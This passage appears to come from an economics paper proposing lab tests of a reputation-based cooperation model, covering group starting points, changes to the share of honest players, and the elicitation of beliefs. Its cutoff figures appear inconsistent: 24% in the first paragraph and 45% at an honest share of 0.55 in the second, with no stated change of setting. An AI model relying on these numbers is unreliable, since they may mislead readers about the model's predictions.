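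The experimenter would then have to start different groups on different sides of the cutoff, for example by truthfully showing them how an earlier group with more or fewer cooperators had behaved. Groups that expect less than 24% of strategic players to cooperate should drift to zero cooperation among those players, and groups that expect more should drift to full cooperation. This is difficult with small groups because chance can put a group on the wrong side. If 20 strategic young players each cooperate with probability 0.3, there is about a 24% chance that four or fewer will cooperate, which would put the group below the cutoff. Starting points of 5% and 60% would be safer than 20% and 30%. A study would also need many separate groups, since each group provides only one final outcome, and Duffy and Ochs had at most four sessions in any treatment.

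Changing the honest share would provide a stricter test. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 should lower the cutoff from 45% to 6%, so a group that starts at 25% should collapse at 0.55 and reach full cooperation at 0.65. The experimenter could also test whether a temporary rise in the honest share has the lasting effect that the model predicts.

The experimenter should also ask subjects how likely they think a clear record is to bring them cooperation later. At b = 3, a strategic player who puts this chance below two thirds should not cooperate, however many computers are in the group. If many subjects below that level cooperated anyway, they would be acting from honesty or habit, and the experimenter would have to count them in the honest share before comparing any group with its predicted cutoff.
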